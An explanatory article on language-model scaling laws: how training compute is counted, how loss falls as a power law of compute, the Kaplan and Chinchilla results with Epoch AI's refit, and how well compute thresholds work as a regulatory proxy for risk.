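# Scaling laws from training compute to loss and capability, and compute as a proxy for risk

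## Compute, loss, capability and risk

Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. The best known describe language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and show that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as more computation goes into its training. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used the amount of training computation, or "compute", as an early sign of which models may be dangerous, and have set legal thresholds at 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively. Inferring a danger to the public from a large amount of compute takes several steps, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

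### Counting operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern of multiplications and additions. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Post-training is any training after that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024), for example, describes using post-training to make models follow instructions, use tools and write better code.

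Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is easy to confuse with the figure chip makers quote, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

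For an ordinary language model anyone can estimate the total from two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the reasoning. When the model processes a token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, because the model multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token to make its prediction. This is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the error would change if each parameter changed a little. Here every parameter enters two multiply-and-add steps, one that carries the error signal back to the previous layer and one that yields the correction to the parameter itself, so the backward pass costs about 4N. Together they come to 6N operations per token,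 and for D tokens of training text

C ≈ 6ND.

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula estimates its training compute as 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Llama Team reports 3.8 × 10^25. Doing that much computation in a week would take about 200,000 A100 chips running at top speed, and chips run well below top speed in real training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. This agreement is only limited evidence for the formula, because published totals probably come from much the same arithmetic.

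The formula ignores the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones in the passage, which grows with the length of the passage. In Kaplan and colleagues' accounting, this would add about 4 percent to the 2N operations per token in the forward pass of a network 16,000 numbers wide that reads 8,000 tokens at a time. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them N has to mean the parameters active for a given token, as in the table of training totals in *UberWeb* (2026).

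Deciding which compute to count is harder. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute used to develop a model, including abandoned training runs and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and, excluding one small robotics model, at most about 14 percent. That was a fair description of practice up to 2024, but it is less reliable now that developers use a lot of compute after pre-training.

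### What the loss measures

The error that a scaling law predicts is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that assigned equal probability to each would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

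An average loss of 2.0 nats per token means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is e^−2, or about 13.5 percent. This can differ a good deal from the ordinary average, because a single very low probability raises the average loss substantially. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent in one place and 3.7 percent in another. The losses are 0.69 and 3.31 nats, which average 2.0, but the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 27 percent.

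Small differences in loss per token become large differences in the probability a model assigns to a long passage. A model with a loss of 1.9 nats per token assigns about 15 percent probability to the correct token, compared with 13.5 percent for a model at 2.0 nats. Over 100 tokens, the better model assigns the true passage about 22,000 times the probability that the other model does. This does not establish whether the better model has more useful abilities.

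No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Several continuations of "she was born in" are reasonable, and no amount of training will reveal which one a particular author chose. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, include a constant for this minimum loss in their formula and identify it with the entropy of natural text. The loss above this minimum is the reducible loss. Both the minimum and the total loss depend on the body of text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Longer tokens mean the model makes fewer but harder predictions. Losses in nats per token are therefore comparable only if the tokens are the same, so some researchers report bits per byte of text instead.

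### Training, validation and test loss

Loss also depends on which text it is measured on. Training loss is measured on the text the model is learning from. Validation loss is measured on text that the developer keeps out of training and uses during development, for example to choose settings or decide when to stop. Test loss is measured on held-out text that the developer ideally doesn't use until the end. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 3 percent of their tokens as a test set. Papers on scaling use "validation" and "test" rather loosely, and the most important distinction here is between text the model has trained on and text it has not.

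If a model trains on each token only once, there is almost no difference between training loss and test loss. The developer measures the loss on each batch before using that batch to adjust the parameters, so the batch is as new to the model as a test set. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on this and used smoothed training loss throughout as an unbiased estimate of test loss. The condition is slightly idealised because text is often copied between web pages, and the Llama Team removed duplicate URLs, documents and lines.

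Training on repeated data widens the gap between training loss and held-out loss. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, many of them for several passes, or epochs, over the same text. Models with fewer unique tokens ended with lower training loss but higher held-out loss, because they had begun to fit the particular text they were trained on. Up to four epochs, the harm was slight. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went four times through 44 billion tokens finished with a held-out loss only 0.5 percent above that of the same model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, used much smaller corpora of 10 to 100 million tokens and found that held-out loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training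 loss kept falling. The turning point also depends on model size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that on a fixed corpus of a billion tokens it came at about 15 epochs for a 127-million-parameter model and at about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

Repeating text affects how well compute works as a yardstick, because the D in 6ND counts a token each time the model sees it. Past the turning point, a developer can raise training compute and get a worse model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on held-out text than one with 600 million, even though they had tuned the number of epochs for each. The effect depends partly on the training method. When they penalised large parameter values about thirty times more heavily than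 is customary, bigger models did better again. Still, the pressure to repeat text is growing. By the figures they cite, the stock of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold each year.

### Power laws

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In its simplest form, with loss L, compute C and two constants k and α,

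L = k · C^(−α).

Kaplan and colleagues found a relation of this form for model size, among other variables. With ample data, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would reduce the loss to about 60 percent of its original value. Each doubling reduces the loss by the same proportion but requires adding twice as many parameters as the one before.

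Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore plot scaling results on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. They can then fit a line to the results from small, cheap models and extend it to forecast the loss of a large, expensive one.

If the reducible loss follows a power law, the total loss is that power law plus a constant floor, so its line gradually flattens. In an invented example, the floor is 1.7 nats, and the reducible loss starts at 1.0 and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. The total falls from 2.7 to 2.2, then 1.95, then 1.83. Someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that more compute was ceasing to help, although the reducible loss halved each time. Over a short range of compute, a power law with a floor is hard to tell from one without, and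 a forecast far beyond the data depends on which is right. In either case, the line summarizes past training runs and is not guaranteed to continue.

### From compute to risk

Scaling laws in this strict sense predict only cross-entropy loss, whereas regulators are concerned with risk. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but they still favour compute thresholds as a first filter.

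The link from compute to loss is the best measured, though it holds only for a given training method and, as results on repeated data show, only if the developer uses the compute sensibly. The link from loss to capability is weaker. Capability here means the ability to do a task, such as answering exam questions or finding a flaw in a program. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model may improve on that average without improving at the task, or may improve at the task abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes a smooth relation between compute and loss and a less predictable one between compute and what a model can do in practice.

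Capability and risk are even less closely related, because risk also depends on the world outside the model. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps both attackers and the people who fix the software. How much harm results depends on factors that scaling experiments don't measure: how many people want to do harm and are able to, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures.

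Errors also accumulate across the three links, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8, which is high by the standards of social science. If the relations were linear and the errors at each link independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the link between capability and risk in this way, but good evidence for each link can still leave a weak case that compute predicts risk.

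### Two jobs for a proxy

How much this weakness matters depends on how the proxy is used, and people who argue about compute often have different uses in mind. One use is to rank models trained at about the same time, so that a regulator with limited staff can decide which of this year's models to examine first. This works if more compute usually goes with more capability among developers using broadly similar methods. The other use is to set a fixed threshold for danger, so that models trained with more than a certain number of operations need precautions and models below it do not, both now and in ten years. That requires a given amount of compute to correspond to the same level of danger even as methods change.

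Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given performance, affects a fixed compute threshold differently from a ranking of models by compute. If the compute required for some capability halves every year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it. The ranking could still hold if all the leading developers had adopted the better methods. It becomes less reliable when models from the same period are developed differently, for example when one developer has much better data or puts far more effort into post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A gap of that size could reverse the order of two models whose compute differs by a factor of three,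 but is very unlikely to reverse the order of two that differ by a factor of a thousand. Compute may therefore correlate very well with capability across many orders of magnitude but be of little help in ranking the models near the top, where the regulator has to choose.

Setting a compute threshold is also difficult because the same level of capability can become more or less dangerous over time. If defences improve, the threshold could stay the same or rise even as the compute needed for that capability falls. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold would have to fall. But they also list the number of willing attackers as a relevant factor, and if that number grew, the threshold might have to fall faster.

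One proposed fix is to count effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for algorithmic progress relative to a reference method. A model trained with half as many operations as its predecessor but twice the efficiency would have the same effective compute. This would make models from different years easier to compare, at least on capability. However, a developer can calculate raw compute from a training plan before training starts, but can measure a new method's efficiency only from the finished model's performance. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute for now, largely because it is so hard to measure.

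## Loss falls as a power law of compute (2017–2020)

Researchers had seen signs since at least 2001 that a language program's error falls as a power law in the amount of text it learns from. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese search company, ran the first broad test. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* measured how error changed with the amount of training data, not compute, in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.

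They took subsets of each training set, starting with a small fraction of the data and roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error fell as a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.31 for image classification, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for language models that predict whole words. Halving the error therefore takes about nine times the data for images and about 39,000 times for language. Existing theory mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which would require only four times or twice the data.

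Changing the model's design moved the line up or down without changing its slope. Two quite different recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, had exponents within about 1 percent of each other. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that made the slope steeper. They expected every curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible error, but none of their real applications had reached that point.

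When their largest language models did worse than the fitted power law, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings, tuned the training further, and closed much of the gap. This was sensible engineering, but it affects how to read all later work of this kind, because the power law describes well-tuned training and a researcher can always blame a bad result on tuning before blaming the law.

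Two later works built on these results, but neither made compute the main variable. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used the curves to project how much data each field would need to reach a target accuracy. Language would need the most because its exponents were small. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which draws heavily on earlier published work, fitted error as a joint function of data and model size.

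### Three laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI, did so in January 2020. They trained transformers, the network design that most large language models still use, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. Nearly all the models fell on one line when loss was plotted against size measured this way, whereas with embeddings included, loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size.

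The training text, WebText2, came from web pages that Reddit users linked to and other users upvoted at least a few times. It held 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, and some runs used subsets as small as 22 million tokens. A standard run made 250,000 updates to the parameters, each based on about half a million tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the full set. Kaplan and colleagues saw no overfitting on the full set except possibly in the largest models.

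They fitted one formula for each resource that might be in short supply:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the dataset and C the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The first formula applies to models trained nearly to convergence on ample data. The second applies to a large model trained on limited data until the held-out loss stops falling. The third assumes that the developer splits the compute optimally between model size and length of training. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

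| Resource in short supply | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, optimally spent | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The formula predicts a loss of 2.66 nats per token at 1 petaflop/s-day, 2.37 at 10, 2.11 at 100 and 1.88 at 1,000.

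Kaplan and colleagues fitted the exponent of 0.050 to adjusted compute figures. Most of their runs used a fixed batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between updates), which they knew wasted some compute, so they estimated how much each run would have needed with a much smaller batch. The unadjusted runs gave an exponent of 0.057. The two fits nearly agree within the range of the experiments but differ widely when extended far beyond it. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute with an exponent of 0.050, and about 190,000 times with 0.057.

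### Bigger models or longer training

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. To find the best compromise, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S updates:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2.1 × 10^3 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss that a model of this size would approach if training went on indefinitely. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. Compute is roughly 6 × N × S × the batch size, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model lowers the first term but allows fewer updates, which raises the second. The second term shrinks quickly with further training because its exponent is ten times larger. The best use of the compute is therefore to train a big model and stop when its loss is still about 10 percent above the value it would eventually reach.

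On this reasoning, the best model size grows as C^0.73, so with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They calculated that, compared with the usual practice of training until the loss was within about 2 percent of its final value, their method would use 2.7 times as many parameters but 65 percent less compute to reach the same loss.

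They reached this advice in two ways. The formula above predicts that model size should grow as C^0.71 and the loss should fall as C^(−0.054), and reading the best model size off the training runs gave C^0.73 and C^(−0.050). But both methods used the same runs, so any fault in the training would have affected both. Hestness and colleagues had already given some reason for doubt by finding that the best model size grew more slowly than the dataset, roughly as D^0.7 for word-level language models. Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement without explaining it, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues revised the rule to give data a much larger share.

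Errors in the rule did not necessarily waste much compute at any one scale. The same formulas imply that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach a given loss. A wrong exponent becomes a problem when it is followed over many orders of magnitude of compute, because the error in model size grows with each one.

### Shape and other kinds of text

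For a given number of parameters, the network's shape made little difference to its loss. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, and Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. But when loss falls as C^(−0.05), lowering it by 3 percent through compute alone takes about 1.8 times as much compute, so better methods that reduce loss only slightly can substitute for a lot of hardware.

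Recurrent networks matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones, where a good prediction depends on text much further back. So the scaling laws describe transformers trained in a particular way, and a different design can have a different curve.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The loss was higher on these texts than on WebText2, but it also fell as models grew, and the gap stayed roughly constant, though their graph shows it growing very slowly. If two models had the same loss on WebText2, they also did about equally well on the other texts, however long each had trained. This is good evidence that larger models were learning more than the peculiarities of one dataset, but the tests measured only prediction, on fairly ordinary kinds of written text.

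### A line with no floor

None of the three laws includes a minimum loss. The compute formula gives a loss of 1 nat at 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days, and the predicted loss approaches zero as compute increases further. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not fall to zero and expected the trend to flatten, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports a contradiction between two of its fits. If developers follow its advice on model size, the amount of training data grows only as about C^0.26. The data law then allows the loss to fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), while the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.05). On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. At least one of the fits must fail by that point, because beyond it the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data could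 support.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, and warned that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that it might mark the point where a transformer had extracted all the reliable information in the text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the floor. If so, no amount of compute could halve the loss of a model at 2.66 nats. The factor of a million is therefore best read as a measure of how shallow the slope is, not as a prediction that a million times the compute would halve the loss.

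Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a floor to the formula and found that it fitted images, video, mathematics problems and captioned pictures well. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, they estimated the floor at 599 nats per image from the data trend and 602 from the compute trend. They could not meaningfully estimate the floor for language, even with results from the largest models then available. They also used small images to re-examine the contradiction between the compute and data curves. They hypothesized that larger models learn so efficiently from each example that the compute curve would bend to meet the data curve, and showed that changing one exponent by 5 percent shifts the projections substantially.

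Leaving out the floor also distorts the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits results from six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a constant for the floor. The exponent for model size differs by nearly a factor of two between the fits, and the average squared error by almost a factor of ten. The small exponents reported in 2020 are thus partly a product of the chosen formula, although the losses within the measured range are real.

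A good theory could predict where the line should bend, but Kaplan and colleagues had none. They called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. One recent attempt to explain it, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law with the number of tokens before it, down to a limit. In this account, a model's loss falls as it learns to use longer stretches of context. The derivation would tie the slope to a property of language, but only if the hypothesis is true.

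### GPT-3 as a test

In May 2020, four months after the scaling paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than any model in that paper. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, from one with 125 million parameters up to GPT-3, all on the same number of tokens. They followed the scaling paper's advice to favour size over data. Their model with about 3 billion parameters, for instance, was almost ten times larger than RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, but took about the same compute to train because it processed far fewer tokens.

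Brown and colleagues plotted held-out loss against compute for the eight models and six much smaller ones, and found that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure". Henighan and colleagues list an exponent of 0.048 for these models, compared with 0.050 in the older formula. At the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3, the older formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats and the newer one 1.73. This slightly overstates the agreement, since Brown and colleagues used a different mix of text and passages twice as long, both of which affect the loss, so GPT-3 was mainly a test of whether the power law would continue.

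GPT-3 was a real test of the trend, because OpenAI had published the trend before the results and many people expected the gains to run out. But the test was narrow, because GPT-3 was a single model at the far end of the graph, and a slight departure there could be chance or the start of a bend. GPT-3 used about a third of the compute at the crossing point, which is 10^4 petaflop/s-days. Developers have since gone well past that point. Meta pre-trained its largest Llama 3 model with roughly forty times the compute at the crossing point, and with far more data than the 2020 rule called for.

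### The scaling hypothesis

Some readers saw GPT-3 as evidence for a much larger claim, which the writer Gwern set out in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to reduce the loss. In a weaker form, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each component of intelligence but can then scale each one up.

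The argument for the strong form is based on what a model must learn to predict text. Early in training, most of the improvement comes from learning simple facts, such as which letters are common and which strings are words. Once the model has learned these, the remaining errors involve grammar, then consistency over many sentences, then cause and effect. These errors are rare, so fixing them barely changes the average loss. Gwern estimates that a model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, the last small reductions in loss are the valuable ones because they require something like understanding.

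The pronoun example also shows why we can't tell from the loss curve what a model has learned. An improvement of 0.02 bits might come from mastering pronouns, or from memorising a few more facts about many subjects. This was partly why Gwern had once doubted the idea. A model might keep absorbing surface detail without learning to reason, or might need more text than exists. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered those doubts, but he didn't know what a model with a still lower loss would be able to do, and he knew of nobody who did.

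His essay also overstates how far the loss had fallen. It says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter, and even that compares results on different text. A modest fall in loss had accompanied a striking change in what the model could do. This may support the argument that the last bits are valuable, but it makes abilities harder to forecast from loss.

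Some people doubted that lower loss would mean greater intelligence. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the enthusiasts' argument back to the premise that loss will keep falling with scale, and predicts that larger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That prediction has fared badly, but later systems differ from GPT-3 in their training as well as their size, so their success doesn't show that scale alone was enough. Gwern concluded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, two years after GPT-3, that his hypothesis was holding up.

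The scaling papers were more cautious about abilities. Kaplan and colleagues left to future work the question of whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They suggested that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies produced it. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks and found that most scores improved fairly smoothly with model size, although it still did poorly on some tests of reading and inference. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* points out that forecasting such scores requires separate curves.

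None of these scaling curves measures danger. The experiments that established the power law recorded only loss, which is calculated the same way whether the text is a recipe or instructions for making a weapon. Brown and colleagues did discuss misuse, and reported that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from those written by humans, which is clearly relevant to disinformation.

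## How compute is spent changes the loss it buys (2022)

For two years after Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to favour size over data, the largest language models kept growing while their training sets did not. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind argued that such models were far too big for the compute spent on them.

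### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data.

One method was to train each of a fixed set of model sizes for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and compare the training curves. For any given amount of compute, the run with the lowest loss at that point gives the best model size and number of tokens. Power laws fitted to 1,500 such points had both quantities growing as C^0.50, where C is compute.

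"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also compared models trained with equal compute. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, it trained models of many sizes, giving smaller models more tokens so that every run used the same amount of compute. At each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because very small models have too little capacity and very large ones are trained on too little text. Across the lowest points of the nine curves, the best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51, where C is training compute.

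Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted values implied that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.46.

A developer with ten times the compute should use roughly three times the parameters and three times the data, according to all three estimates. Under Kaplan's 2020 rule, the developer would have used five times the parameters and twice the data. By the new estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules at 10^21 FLOP by training a 4.74-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's rule and a 2.80-billion-parameter model sized by their own. The smaller model finished with the lower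 loss.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The researchers estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this at full scale, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent, over 7 points better than Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Forecasters surveyed in 2021 had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run because it was smaller.

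The comparison did not fully isolate the effect of how compute was spent. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and found that the new one lowered the loss by itself. They slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of text too, and they had only these two comparable runs at that scale. Still, the margin was wide, and they had predicted its direction from hundreds of smaller runs.

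### The error in the fitted formula

When extended to large models, the formula gave a different result from the other two estimates. For a 67-billion-parameter model, it implied 4.1 trillion tokens, while the training curves implied 1.5 trillion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI investigated why. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published graph that showed each run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five outliers trained on very little data for their size, and refitted the same formula.

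| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original fit failed because the fitting program stopped too early. Such a program adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the total error, and stops when further steps hardly help. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over their runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look tiny. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The narrow range their paper gave for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455, had been a warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. The original paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

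With the corrected constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51 and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70. All three estimates now agree, which is reassuring, though they draw on largely the same training runs.

The corrected fit is also much less certain than was reported for the original. The standard error of B is more than half of B, and at 10^26 FLOP the data are compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, or models of about 2 trillion down to 0.6 trillion parameters. Moderate mistakes in choosing this ratio still have little effect on loss, as they did under Kaplan and colleagues' formulas.

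### Three models with similar compute

The table applies the formula, with the corrected constants, to Gopher, Chinchilla and a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, to show how much the split between model size and data can matter. The total loss is the floor of 1.817 nats plus one term for limited size and one for limited data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
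|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss comes from its shortage of training data, and making the model larger would have done little to lower that part of the loss. A model trained on only 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla's predicted loss.

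The hypothetical model has the opposite problem, because its 8 billion parameters limit how much it can gain from 15 trillion tokens. As a result, it has the highest predicted loss of the three models despite using the most compute. A developer could reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute by training a model with about 34 billion parameters on 640 billion tokens.

Such over-training can still make sense because the smaller model takes about a quarter as much compute to run. If processing each token takes 2N operations, the 8-billion-parameter model recovers its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. A popular product may well exceed that. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) describe training past the compute-optimal point as increasingly common in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, and cite work by Sardana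 and Frankle showing that expected use shifts the best choice towards smaller models. A high training total can therefore reflect a plan to serve many users cheaply. Other researchers have tried to predict the test scores of over-trained models directly.

The ranking of Gopher and the small model is uncertain. The original, faulty constants reverse their order, with a predicted loss of 1.94 for the small model and 1.97 for Gopher. Chinchilla has the lowest predicted loss with either set of constants. The prediction for the small model also extrapolates far beyond the data, since 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the longest run in the experiments.

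There is evidence that the formula errs in this region. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested it on two large sets of runs in *Skaling* and found it accurate in the middle of the range but wrong by up to several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. When fitted to shorter runs, the formula predicted longer ones with an average error of 1.4 percent on one set and 2.0 percent on the other. At a loss of 2 nats, that is an error of 0.03 to 0.04 nats, more than the gap between Gopher and the small model.

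Videau and colleagues trace the error to the way the formula adds its two terms, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In their measurements, bigger models gained more from extra data. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k before adding the floor, so that k = 1 gives the original formula. This cut the errors on longer runs by more than half. For runs larger in both size and data, the error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on one set but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on the other.

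*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that scaling laws fitted to runs with a single ratio of training tokens to parameters predict poorly at other ratios. A developer who has only trained models at 20 tokens per parameter therefore has little basis for forecasting the loss of the hypothetical model, which has roughly 1,900.

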